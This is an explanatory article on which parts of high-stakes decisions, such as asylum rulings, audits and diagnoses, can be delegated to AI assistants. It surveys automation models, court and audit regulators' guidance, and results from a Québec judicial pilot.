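# Which parts of a high-stakes decision can be delegated to AI assistants

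## How an expert decision breaks into subtasks

Doctors, auditors, intelligence analysts and judges make decisions that can deprive other people of their health, money or liberty. The subtasks of each decision are finding the relevant material, condensing it, judging which sources to believe, weighing the evidence, reaching a conclusion and explaining it. Professionals have long passed some of this work to clerks and junior colleagues. AI assistants, meaning software built on large language models that can search, summarise, compare and draft text, can now attempt every subtask. Delegation means letting an assistant, human or AI, do a subtask so that the decision-maker works from the result. A reserved task is a subtask that, according to some rule or argument, the decision-maker must do in person. Much of the debate about AI in these professions is about which subtasks to delegate and which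 to reserve.

### An invented protection claim

A schoolteacher has fled her country and applied for protection as a refugee. The government refused, and she has appealed to a tribunal, where a single judge must decide whether she would face persecution if she returned. She says police in her home town detained her twice because she had organised a strike. The judge has an 80-page transcript of her interview, twelve reports on conditions in the country, and a letter from a doctor who examined scars on her wrists.

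The first subtask is retrieval, which means finding the passages in the twelve reports, and any earlier rulings, that bear on how police in her province treat strike organisers. Suppose the ninth report has one paragraph about officers there freeing detainees for bribes, which would explain why they let her go. If the search misses that paragraph, the result is an omission, which is relevant material that a search or summary leaves out and that someone who reads only the output cannot see.

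Summarising turns the 80 pages into something the judge can keep in mind, perhaps a two-page chronology. The teacher dates her first arrest to March on page 14 and to May on page 61. A chronology that lists her as "arrested in the spring" would be accurate but would omit the discrepancy.

The judge also has to decide how far to believe her, which is a credibility judgment. The two dates may mean that she invented the story, or only that she misremembered or the interpreter made a mistake. The judge must also decide how much the doctor's letter proves, since the scars are consistent with tight restraints but other injuries could leave similar marks. Evaluation means weighing all of this together. Even if the judge believes every word, the police may have lost interest in a strike that ended four years ago, and the country reports may conflict on whether they have.

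The weighing ends in a decision to allow or dismiss the appeal. The judge, or someone drafting for the judge, then writes the reasons, which the teacher, the government and perhaps a higher court will read. Finally, the judge signs off, formally adopting the draft as their own and making it a ruling.

Other professions do similar work under other names.

| Subtask | Protection claim | Diagnosis | Audit | Intelligence assessment |
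|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find relevant passages and rulings | Pull past records, test results and guidelines | Select invoices, contracts and bank confirmations | Search agency reporting and open sources |
| Summarising | Condense the transcript | Condense the patient's history | Condense ledgers and long contracts | Condense a stream of reports |
| Credibility judgment | Believe the claimant? | Rely on the patient's account, or on an odd test result? | Accept the managers' explanation? | Trust the informant? |
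| Evaluation | Weigh the risk on return | Weigh the candidate diagnoses | Weigh whether the errors matter to the accounts as a whole | Weigh rival explanations |
| Decision | Allow or dismiss | Settle on a diagnosis | Choose the form of the audit opinion | Settle on a judgment and a level of confidence |
| Written reasons | Ruling | Clinical note | Working papers and report | Assessment with its sourcing |
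| Sign-off | Judge signs | Doctor signs the note | Audit partner signs the report | Senior officer releases it |

The columns do not match perfectly. A doctor can revise a diagnosis when the next test result arrives, but a judge can seldom reopen a ruling, so a retrieval mistake that a hospital may discover within days may never come to light in a tribunal. An intelligence analyst decides what to report, and a minister or commander then decides what to do about it.

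### Dividing work between people and machines

Engineers and psychologists were dividing this kind of work long before language models existed. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) asked what people and machines should each do in future air traffic control. Their answer included a list of eleven abilities that engineers still call Fitts's list.

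According to this list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part at the right moment, reasoning inductively (from many particulars to a general principle), and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once.

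Read literally, the list would leave retrieval in the protection claim to the judge, because recalling the right fact from a large store was a human strength in 1951. Today it is among the first subtasks that people hand to software. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build, and much of the human side of the list is now out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI performance against human experts, concludes that the most advanced systems have passed documented expert baselines across a broad range of tasks, provided the task is bounded, well specified and checkable. On that account, what remains for people is knowing what to want and being able to verify what they get. The paper warns that people have to keep practising verification, or they will end up approving work without properly checking it.

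The 1951 report has held up better in its doubts about whether people can supervise automatic equipment and step in when it fails. Fitts and colleagues argued that long inactivity makes people bored and inattentive, and that a controller cannot take over sensibly without having followed the traffic for some time beforehand. They proposed that machines instead monitor people and block dangerous mistakes. They presented their view of human monitoring as a hypothesis that needed testing, and a judge reading a summary is more active than a controller watching a screen. But the point about taking over still applies, because a judge who has not followed the evidence is badly placed to notice that the chronology is wrong.

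The list compares people and machines in general and does not break a decision into steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the steps. They distinguished four classes of function that a designer can automate:

1. acquiring information;
2. analysing it;
3. selecting a decision or action;
4. carrying the action out.

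Each subtask can run at any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels. A tribunal, for example, could automate almost all of its searching but none of its deciding. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by its effect on how well the human performs, and also by how reliable the automation is and how harmful bad outcomes would be. They put human performance first because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it, and can add new coordination work.

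*Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) applies the four stages to judges. A judge acquires the relevant case law, analyses it, generates possible outcomes and chooses among them, and implements the choice by writing a verdict. The paper's scale of automation levels shows how much a single stage can vary. At the low end of automated acquisition, the computer gathers and displays material and offers the user filters. At the high end, it filters and ranks the material but displays none of it. Both arrangements would count as "using AI for retrieval", but the judge in the teacher's case could find the ninth report only under the first.

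*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review of research on checking a patient's medicines on admission to hospital, matches this work to the first three stages. Staff gather the best possible history of what the patient takes, identify discrepancies, and resolve them. Updating the list and telling the care team may follow as a fourth stage.

The four stages are coarser than the subtasks in the table, which matters for professional decisions. Condensing the teacher's transcript and deciding whether to believe her both count as analysing information, yet many people would delegate the summary and keep the credibility judgment for themselves. Writing the reasons for a decision doesn't fit neatly into the stages either. In an aircraft, carrying out an action comes after the thinking is over, whereas a judge may discover while writing that the argument about the two dates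 does not work. Barysė and Sarel note that the stages overlap, since nobody can select the most relevant argument without first identifying and analysing it.

The 2000 model remains a standard reference. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites it when describing the allocation of functions as a longstanding problem, and adds a point to which most earlier work gave little attention, that the way work is divided affects which abilities people gain or keep. Someone may understand an AI-supported conclusion and still be unable to reconstruct it. The 1951 report contains an early form of this worry, about pilots who rely on the autopilot and lose their skill at manual control.

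### A necessary human and a corrective one

People's roles in a decision also differ in what happens if they do nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses this difference to clarify two popular but loosely used terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the human can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

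Suppose two tribunals use an AI system to draft rulings. In one, a draft becomes a ruling when the judge approves it. In the other, every draft takes effect after 48 hours unless the judge objects. If both judges fall ill for a week, the first tribunal issues no rulings, while the second's drafts keep taking effect unreviewed. Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role differs in kind between approval and a time-limited veto, although older scales of automation place the two at adjacent levels, five and six, as though the veto only gave the machine a little more authority.

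A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine it has become, because no ruling can be issued without it. The judge's contribution is necessary whether the judge spent two days on the file or forty seconds. This classification doesn't measure how well the judge uses that position. Baum and Laux state explicitly that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, provides no meaningful oversight. They see the same gap between required and effective involvement in European law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a perfunctory sign-off can satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which on their reading calls for a person with the preparation and capacity to intervene.

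The answer also depends on which process one examines. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The teacher's judge can be in the same position. The ruling needs the judge's signature, but if the assistant's selection from the twelve reports goes straight into the file, the judge can only correct that selection, by asking for more or by opening the reports. A rule requiring a human signature therefore protects the final step but doesn't change the earlier ones.

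A person who both runs a process and oversees it has a conflict of roles. Baum and Laux name automation bias as one danger of this conflict. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

### What accountability requires

People often defend the sign-off by saying that it keeps someone accountable. Accountability has many loose meanings, but *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it narrowly enough for an observer to tell whether it is present. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

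In the teacher's case, the judge is the actor and a higher court is one forum. The judge's written reasons are the explanation. The higher court can question them, find them inadequate and set the ruling aside. For a doctor the forum may be a professional regulator, for an auditor an audit regulator, and for an intelligence analyst a superior or an oversight committee.

Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition of accountability because they distinguish being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose a failure may still lead others to redress it. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will examine it. A log of everything the assistant searched and wrote would help a higher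 court, but it would not amount to accountability unless someone had to answer for its contents.

In this definition, the actor is an individual or an organisation that must explain its own conduct. Delegation can make it harder to give that explanation. If asked why the ruling ignores the paragraph about bribes, a judge who read the ninth report can explain why it seemed unimportant, while a judge who worked from the assistant's selection may be able to say only that the paragraph was not in it. Both judges sign the ruling, but whether signing keeps the second judge accountable in practice is an empirical question.

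The work can be divided broadly by function or by case. A split by function treats every case alike, so the assistant might always do the retrieval while the judge always assesses credibility. A split by case sends some whole claims to AI and others to a person, depending on who is likely to do better. Either way, a tribunal, hospital or audit firm needs a criterion that justifies the split, and it needs to consider whether busy professionals will keep to it once they start working from the assistant's output.

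## Delegating preparation and reserving judgment: the rule in courts and tribunals

Most courts with published rules on judges' use of AI divide the work in roughly the same way. An AI assistant may gather, organise and summarise material, while the judge alone assesses the evidence, decides the case and gives the reasons. Judges have long worked this way with clerks, and the rules extend the arrangement to software.

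People who think judges should delegate only preparation argue that the law gives a particular person the power to decide, and that the parties are entitled to that person's judgment. Felsky and Eltis (2024) wrote *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* for the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judiciary. They state that no judge may delegate decision-making authority to a clerk, an administrative assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities".

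Preparation differs from judgment because it leaves the power to decide with the judge. A clerk who puts a file in date order decides nothing about the case, and the judge can check the order against the file. Courts also need the help. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) quotes Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former commercial litigator, who argues that AI could make courts more efficient and asks why only Bay Street, Toronto's business district, should benefit.

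The Philippine Supreme Court took the same position in February 2026, when it adopted a framework under which AI should not replace judicial decision-making (Daily Tribune, *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary*, 2026). Some courts delegate more. Ferrari (2026) describes Chinese initiatives that in certain contexts use software to find cases and draft judgments.

### Human assistants and *Morgan v. United States*

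In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered how much an official may leave to staff. The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum rates that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence or their arguments, and had relied on what his employees told him. The Court held that this would be a serious defect if true, and that the government had to answer the allegation.

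Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted that an examiner could take the evidence and that competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but he required the officer who made the decision to consider and appraise it himself. "The one who decides must hear," Hughes wrote, and by his account hearing could include reading and considering a written record.

*Morgan* concerned an administrator, but its division of work closely resembles the one courts now apply to AI. Sifting evidence corresponds to retrieval, and appraising it corresponds to evaluation. Hughes let subordinates analyse the evidence as well as find it, which is more permissive than some current rules. He also left open how much of the original record the officer must read.

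In a later round of the same litigation, lawyers questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that they should not have done so, comparing him to a judge, whose reasoning is protected from such questioning. Officials have a duty to consider the evidence, but because of this protection the people affected can seldom find out whether they did.

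Felsky and Eltis also compare AI with human assistants. Judges may consult a clerk on a legal question, ask an assistant to proofread a draft, or dictate to speech-recognition software, and none of this counts as judicial decision-making. But Felsky and Eltis also cite *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a challenge to an immigration decision made with AI input. The Federal Court judge held that the decision had to be judged on whether it was reasonable, whether or not anyone had used AI. *Morgan* is instead about whether the official considered the evidence, so an official who read only a summary might pass the test in *Haghshenas* but fail the one in *Morgan*.

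### What the judge delegated in *Evans v HMRC*

In August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal explained in a published decision, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), how he had shared the work with an AI assistant. Eleven appellants were disputing tax on gains made through offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. They asked the tribunal to order HMRC, the UK tax authority, to hand over five categories of documents. McNall decided this request without a hearing.

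The judge used Microsoft's Copilot Chat on the judiciary's private platform and did not name the underlying model. He used it "principally" to summarise the application, four further rounds of written argument and their enclosures. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research. He wrote that the evaluation, the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order had been "entirely mine".

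McNall thought the case well suited to this approach. It was a discrete procedural matter, and the parties had set out their positions entirely in writing. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest or credible.

Written submissions are easier to summarise safely than testimony, because the lawyers have already picked out what they think matters. If a summary drops an argument, the lawyer who made it may notice that the ruling doesn't answer it, and can ask for permission to appeal. In the schoolteacher's protection claim, the submissions may not mention the conflict between March and May, in which case someone has to notice it by reading pages 14 and 61 of the transcript. A judge who hears her in person may also learn from how she responds when asked about it.

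In *Evans*, McNall ordered HMRC to search again partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. They had also pointed to letters that, at least on their face, contradicted HMRC's account. A summary stating only that the taxpayers considered the search inadequate would have been accurate but omitted the eight documents. Much therefore depended on McNall's check of the summaries, and he did not describe how he checked them.

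In *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, the barrister Brendan McGurk (2025) expects litigants to argue that they are entitled to see how an AI system summarised their material and how the judge verified the summary. McNall volunteered his explanation, although judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work. The legal test he cited, from an earlier Upper Tribunal ruling, is whether a fair reading of the decision makes clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. The test applies to the finished text, so a well-written ruling could pass even if the judge had barely checked the summaries.

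### Current rules, task by task

McNall worked under guidance from April 2025 that the senior judges of England and Wales have since replaced. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), issued that October, lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate. It also says that judges "must always read the underlying documents".

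An English judge may ask for an AI summary of the documents but may not rely on it in place of them. The summary can help the judge locate material in the file, but reading the evidence is reserved for the judge.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, adopted the same rule in guidelines dated 14 May 2026. Its judges must not use generative AI for judicial decision-making, but they may use AI to find case materials, produce summaries and chronologies, proofread, and help with legal research. None of these uses replaces reading or listening to evidence and submissions, or finding facts where the decision requires it.

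The two courts disagree about using AI for legal research. The English judges advise against using it to find new information that the judge cannot verify independently, though they accept using it to remind a judge of material the judge would recognise as correct. The Victorian court allows AI as a research aid.

In a 2025 pilot, the Superior Court of Québec configured AI tools to find and reproduce passages from particular legal texts but to refuse to summarise long ones, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). England's advice is nearly the opposite, favouring the use of AI to summarise texts over its use to find legal sources.

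| Task | England and Wales | Victoria | Québec trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding case material | Document analysis tested in pilots | Allowed | No tool provided |
| Summarising case material | Potentially useful, but the judge must read the originals | Allowed, including chronologies, but no substitute for the evidence | Tools set to decline lengthy texts |
| Legal research | Not recommended for finding new material the judge cannot verify | Allowed as an aid | Limited to finding and reproducing passages from set texts |
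| Assessing evidence and deciding | Reserved for the judge | Reserved for the judge | Tools set to decline |
| Writing | Accessible-language drafting tested in pilots | Proofreading allowed | Revision and translation allowed, but no draft judgments |

Both approaches have merit. A judge can check a reproduced article against the statute in a minute, although this does not show whether the tool missed a second relevant article. To fully check a summary, a judge has to read the source, which the English rule requires anyway.

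In September 2026, Québec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced common guidelines for judges on using generative AI. The chief judges declared that generative AI cannot do the work of judging "même en partie" (even in part), according to the Cour supérieure du Québec's press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). The guidelines are recommendations, intended particularly for courts that have no authorised, secure tool of their own.

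Québec's courts allow AI for certain supporting tasks, but not as a replacement for reasoning, assessing evidence or deliberating, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects that the courts' guidelines list prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly.

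Summaries of evidence show why "even in part" is hard to apply. Critics of the rule argue that choosing which parts of a transcript matter is already part of assessing it, which would make such a summary forbidden. But if that choice is clerical work, the summary counts as a supporting task.

The Canadian Judicial Council released a second edition of its guidelines in October 2026. Mach reports that their aim has moved from raising awareness of the risks to encouraging judges to use AI in keeping with judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. The high-risk category departs from a simple division between preparation and judgment, because it covers uses that call for special care but are not off limits.

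Under the new edition, judges will not typically have to disclose their use of AI any more than their use of a law clerk, but courts as institutions must be transparent about which tools they use and how. The Supreme Court of Canada follows the principles in the Council's guidelines, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. The Federal Court has indicated that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public, which is a weaker commitment than a ban.

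On 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which describes its approach as "cautious but positive". *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable, according to passages quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Pilots have covered summarising, chronologies and document analysis, and have tested how much human checking these tasks need.

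That universal duty to verify may become hard to meet. Felsky and Eltis warned in a 2024 footnote that people may not be able to verify AI models' content as the models evolve.

The courts also give different kinds of reasons for keeping some tasks from AI. The English judges advise against using it for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason is about the products of 2025, and better products would weaken it. The Canadian rule against delegating decisions applies however good the program is.

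### The line in EU law

The EU has written a similar distinction into law. An annex to its AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk AI systems, including those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a set of facts. The Act allows these systems but requires their providers, among other things, to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make effective human oversight possible.

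Article 6(3) creates an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It covers systems intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
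- perform a task preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exception.

According to Recital 61, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". AI used for purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising rulings or helping staff communicate, does not count as high-risk.

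A chronology of the teacher's interview falls between these examples. It prepares for an assessment, but researching and interpreting facts for a judge is on the high-risk list. The provider would have to show that the chronology does not materially influence the outcome, and a chronology that dates the arrest only as "in the spring" might do so. The legal classification therefore depends partly on how much a summary affects its reader.

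Under the Act's original timetable, the rules for these listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk obligations until as late as December 2027. Whether providers of AI systems for courts must already comply depends on the adoption of that proposal.

### A trial with 22 judges in Québec

Few courts have published data on how judges use AI. The Superior Court of Québec ran a 98-day pilot of AI tools from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026. Forty-two judges volunteered. The court grouped them by subject, region and comfort with technology, then drew 22 at random from those groups. One group of participants had access to the tools throughout, a second lost access before the end, and a third gained it late. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the participants needed so much support.

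The judges received nine specialised AI agents built in Microsoft Copilot Studio. One revised text, one translated, one corrected citations and one gave technical support. Four searched particular statutes, and the last reproduced passages from an internal handbook on family law. Before the launch, Microsoft updated the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the court had to retest every agent. OpenAI had released stronger models by then, so the results come from technology that was already dated.

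The court configured the agents to refuse requests to help with a decision, draft a judgment, interpret legal texts, give a legal opinion or summarize lengthy texts. It also disabled web browsing and told judges not to enter personal information or confidential information about ongoing cases.

Most of the 893 recorded sessions were for language work. The writing assistant accounted for 479 and the translator for 154, while the four statute agents together accounted for 149. The court's table shows that use fell by 15% for the Criminal Code agent and 45% for the bankruptcy agent, although the court states that use of every agent grew.

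Nineteen judges answered the final survey, and six reported using the agents to summarise texts or documents. Some of these may have been short texts, which the settings allowed. But the court acknowledges that determined users could get around its instructions to the agents, so a rule built into a tool may not reliably prevent people from delegating a reserved subtask.

Staff also tested each agent with ten questions or texts. The translator averaged 9.8 out of 10 and the writing assistant 9.3. The four statute agents averaged between 7.8 and 9.0. They quoted the expected article word for word every time, but only 80% of the bankruptcy agent's answers were complete, compared with 70% for each of the two civil law agents and 50% for the Criminal Code agent. A judge who reads an accurate quotation may not be able to tell that the answer is incomplete.

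These scores are rough because the testers wrote the questions themselves, graded the answers against their own expectations and could send a follow-up prompt when the first answer was incomplete. The court expects lower scores on the more complicated questions that judges ask in practice.

Of the 19 survey respondents, 84% agreed that the agents helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, and the same share found the agents useful and not harmful to their professional autonomy or judgment. About 74% considered the answers reliable enough for preparatory use, although 47% said the answers needed significant verification. About 63% wanted the court to offer the tools to all its judges.

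Satisfaction depended heavily on how the court had arranged access. All seven respondents with full access called the experience positive, as did five of the six who joined late, but only one of the six who lost access. Half of those who lost access considered AI compatible with the judicial function, compared with everyone in the other groups. The groups are very small, but all three used the same agents, so the ratings may partly reflect how judges felt about losing access.

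Surveys are even weaker evidence of whether AI affected the judges' decisions. No respondent reported that it had, but a judge who accepted a misleading answer without noticing could not have reported it. The court recorded fewer than ten cases of invented information across all sessions and tests, counting only those that somebody caught. In one test, the citation agent made up an author's first name. Users still gave the agent a 90.9% approval rate, and the court suggests that they may not notice such rare failures.

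To find out whether the agents changed decisions, the court would have needed to compare judges' work with and without them on the same files, ideally with known errors planted in the agents' output. The trial also had little bearing on the disputed question of summarising evidence, because judges were not supposed to enter confidential case material and the agents were set to refuse long texts.

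## The same rule in auditing, intelligence analysis and medicine

In auditing, intelligence analysis and medicine, much as in the courts, other people gather and prepare material and an expert is responsible for the conclusion. The professions differ in how much of the original material the expert has to examine. A judge in England must read the underlying documents, while an audit partner can properly sign an opinion on a large company's accounts without reading any invoices.

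### How an audit partner supervises staff

An audit opinion states whether a company's accounts are free from material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. A partner leads the audit team and signs the opinion, but junior members usually do most of the testing.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), uses specific wording in its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021) to show which tasks an audit partner may delegate. If a requirement states that the partner "shall take responsibility for" something, the partner may assign the work to suitably skilled team members. If that phrase is missing, the partner must fulfil the requirement in person, although others may supply information. XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, explains the international version in the same way. The current UK edition, *ISA (UK) 220*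 (2025), updates the 2021 revision.

Directing staff, supervising them and reviewing their work are all duties that the partner can share out. Among other things, the partner must personally:

- review the documentation of significant matters and judgments, including contentious ones;
- determine, from the documentation and from discussion with the team, that the evidence supports the conclusions;
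- review the accounts and the audit report before dating the report;
- determine that they were involved enough, throughout the audit, to have a basis for approving the significant judgments.

Most of these reserved tasks are reviews of other people's work. The partner must know how the team reached its difficult conclusions but does not have to repeat the tests behind them.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, takes a similar approach. Under its standard *AS 1201*, a reviewer checks that staff did the work and documented it, that the work achieved its objectives, and that the results support the conclusions. The amount of supervision depends on the company, the task, the risk of misstatement, and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. Senior staff may help the partner supervise, but their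 help does not reduce the partner's responsibility.

The American standard also requires every team member to bring significant accounting and auditing issues to their supervisors, along with any disagreements or concerns about those issues. A partner who reads only the working papers depends on this requirement, because a junior's doubt about a manager's explanation may never be recorded there. An AI assistant can flag uncertainty if its designers have told it to, but it has no professional duty to do so and cannot lose a licence for staying silent.

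### Relying on an expert whose work the auditor cannot redo

Auditors sometimes need knowledge they don't have. For example, if a company's accounts depend on how much oil lies under its land, the audit team might hire a petroleum engineer to estimate the reserves.

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019) leaves the auditor solely responsible for the opinion in this situation. Before accepting the engineer's conclusion as evidence, the auditor must evaluate whether the engineer is competent, capable and objective, and learn enough about the field to set the engineer's task and judge the result. The auditor must then consider whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with other evidence, whether the important assumptions and methods make sense, and whether the source data are relevant, complete and accurate. If the work falls short, the auditor must agree further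 work with the engineer or carry out additional procedures.

The auditor might compare the engineer's production figures with the company's sales records, or ask why the estimate assumes a higher recovery rate than last year's. The auditor can do both without modeling an oil field. The standard also stops the auditor from publicly sharing the blame with the expert. A report with a clean opinion may not mention the expert unless the law requires it, and if it does, it must state that the mention doesn't reduce the auditor's responsibility.

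In January 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards that the UK adapts, tightened this rule by adding a paragraph that explicitly bars auditors from using an expert who lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. Auditors previously had to infer this ban. The IAASB made it explicit partly to limit exceptions and differing interpretations, according to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2026). The FRC's *Consultation on narrow scope amendments to ISA (UK) 620* (2026) records that the UK followed in September.

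AI tools do not fit easily into either set of rules. The UK standards define an audit team as people who perform audit procedures, and an auditor's expert as an individual or organisation with expertise outside accounting and auditing. A language model that reads contracts for an auditor meets neither definition. It does work that a junior auditor would do, but the auditor cannot interview it about its interests or rely on its professional training. Regulators have therefore treated AI mainly as a tool that a firm must test before its staff use it.

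### Two ways of checking AI in an audit

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) covers tools that carry out audit procedures and tools that draft working papers or check them for omissions. In March 2026 the FRC added guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, which can take several steps toward a goal without instructions at each one. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls this the first such guidance from any audit regulator.

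The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a faulty output from a sound output that someone misuses. An auditor might ask a tool to find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts. If the auditor then mistakes the accurate result for a summary of everything in the contracts, they may miss a clause that requires the company to pay for something else.

The guidance describes two hypothetical cases that require very different amounts of human checking. In one, a firm uses a language model to summarise a client's board minutes. The tool summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. Its instructions are to include anything of doubtful relevance and cite the passage behind each statement. Even so, the auditor must read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate, and look more closely at passages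 that are surprising or affect the risk assessment.

This resembles the English judges' rule on summaries, but the hypothetical firm's reason is more provisional, since a better model could change its decision. The firm considers whether a more complex system could produce summaries good enough for auditors to skip the minutes. It decides that current models leave too much uncertainty, and that having someone read the minutes is a more efficient way to gain the confidence it needs.

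In the other case, the firm uses AI to choose which sales contracts to test. The model extracts terms that may signal a risk of misstated revenue, such as refund rights, and evaluates those that need interpretation. A separate component turns the findings into a score for each contract. Auditors then test every contract that scores above a threshold. They check whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, but they don't check each contract's classification.

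Suppose the company has 2,000 contracts and 60 score above the threshold. If the model misreads a refund clause in one of the other 1,940, that contract is left out of the sample and probably nobody on the team reads it. The firm can lower the threshold to catch more of these errors, but the team then has to test more contracts. The firm also tests the tool beforehand on varied contracts, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and instructs it to refer uncertain cases to a person. Because nobody routinely corrects the classifications later, the FRC considers performance in these tests a good proxy for performance in use.

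Here the AI evaluates contract terms as well as retrieving them, and its evaluation determines which evidence the auditor sees. The FRC accepts this because the auditor still tests the selected contracts and may have other evidence about revenue. An audit aims at reasonable assurance, not certainty, and auditors were already testing samples before AI. The guidance allows for a tool that is more likely to produce faulty output if using it makes a wrong audit opinion less likely overall than the alternatives would.

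The contracts below the threshold are the weak point. The FRC expects auditors to stay alert for signs that these contracts are riskier than the tool indicated, but auditors have to notice those signs mainly while testing other contracts. Testing the tool in advance also helps less if a client's contracts differ from the test set, so the firm in the example sets criteria for when teams may use the tool.

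The guidance defines a "human in the loop" as anyone who directs, authorises or reviews a system while it runs, which is broader than Baum and Laux's use of the term. Under this definition, even an auditor who only glances over the list of 60 contracts could count.

American regulators have written less about AI. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, says that the PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not address AI specifically, so firms assume that older standards permit its use with proper validation. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), board member Christina Ho says that the PCAOB has fallen behind and that firms need clear principles for validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality. An earlier PCAOB staff report found that firms used generative AI mostly for administrative and research tasks,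 such as drafting memos. By March 2026, the FRC was describing UK firms as adopting generative and agentic tools "at pace".

### Scepticism as a human duty

Auditors must exercise professional scepticism, which means questioning evidence and staying alert to signs of error or fraud. The UK standard requires the partner to stress its importance to every team member. The standard also lists unconscious bias and a lack of time or staff as possible obstacles to scepticism.

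Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned that AI may erode auditors' scepticism if it influences their judgment without robust governance, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Speakers from the board called for a "human-in-the-lead" model. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that the current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

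The FRC suggests that firms train staff to expect a tool's output to be fluent and confident even when it is wrong. It also suggests that reviewers form an independent view, for instance by identifying the risks of misstatement themselves and comparing them with the tool's list. Reading only the tool's list would make it harder to notice a missing risk.

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an October practice aid from the American Institute of CPAs that covers the use of AI by both auditors and their clients. The aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. If a company's model has produced an estimate and the auditor's model rates it as reasonable, a person still has to ask what data each model used.

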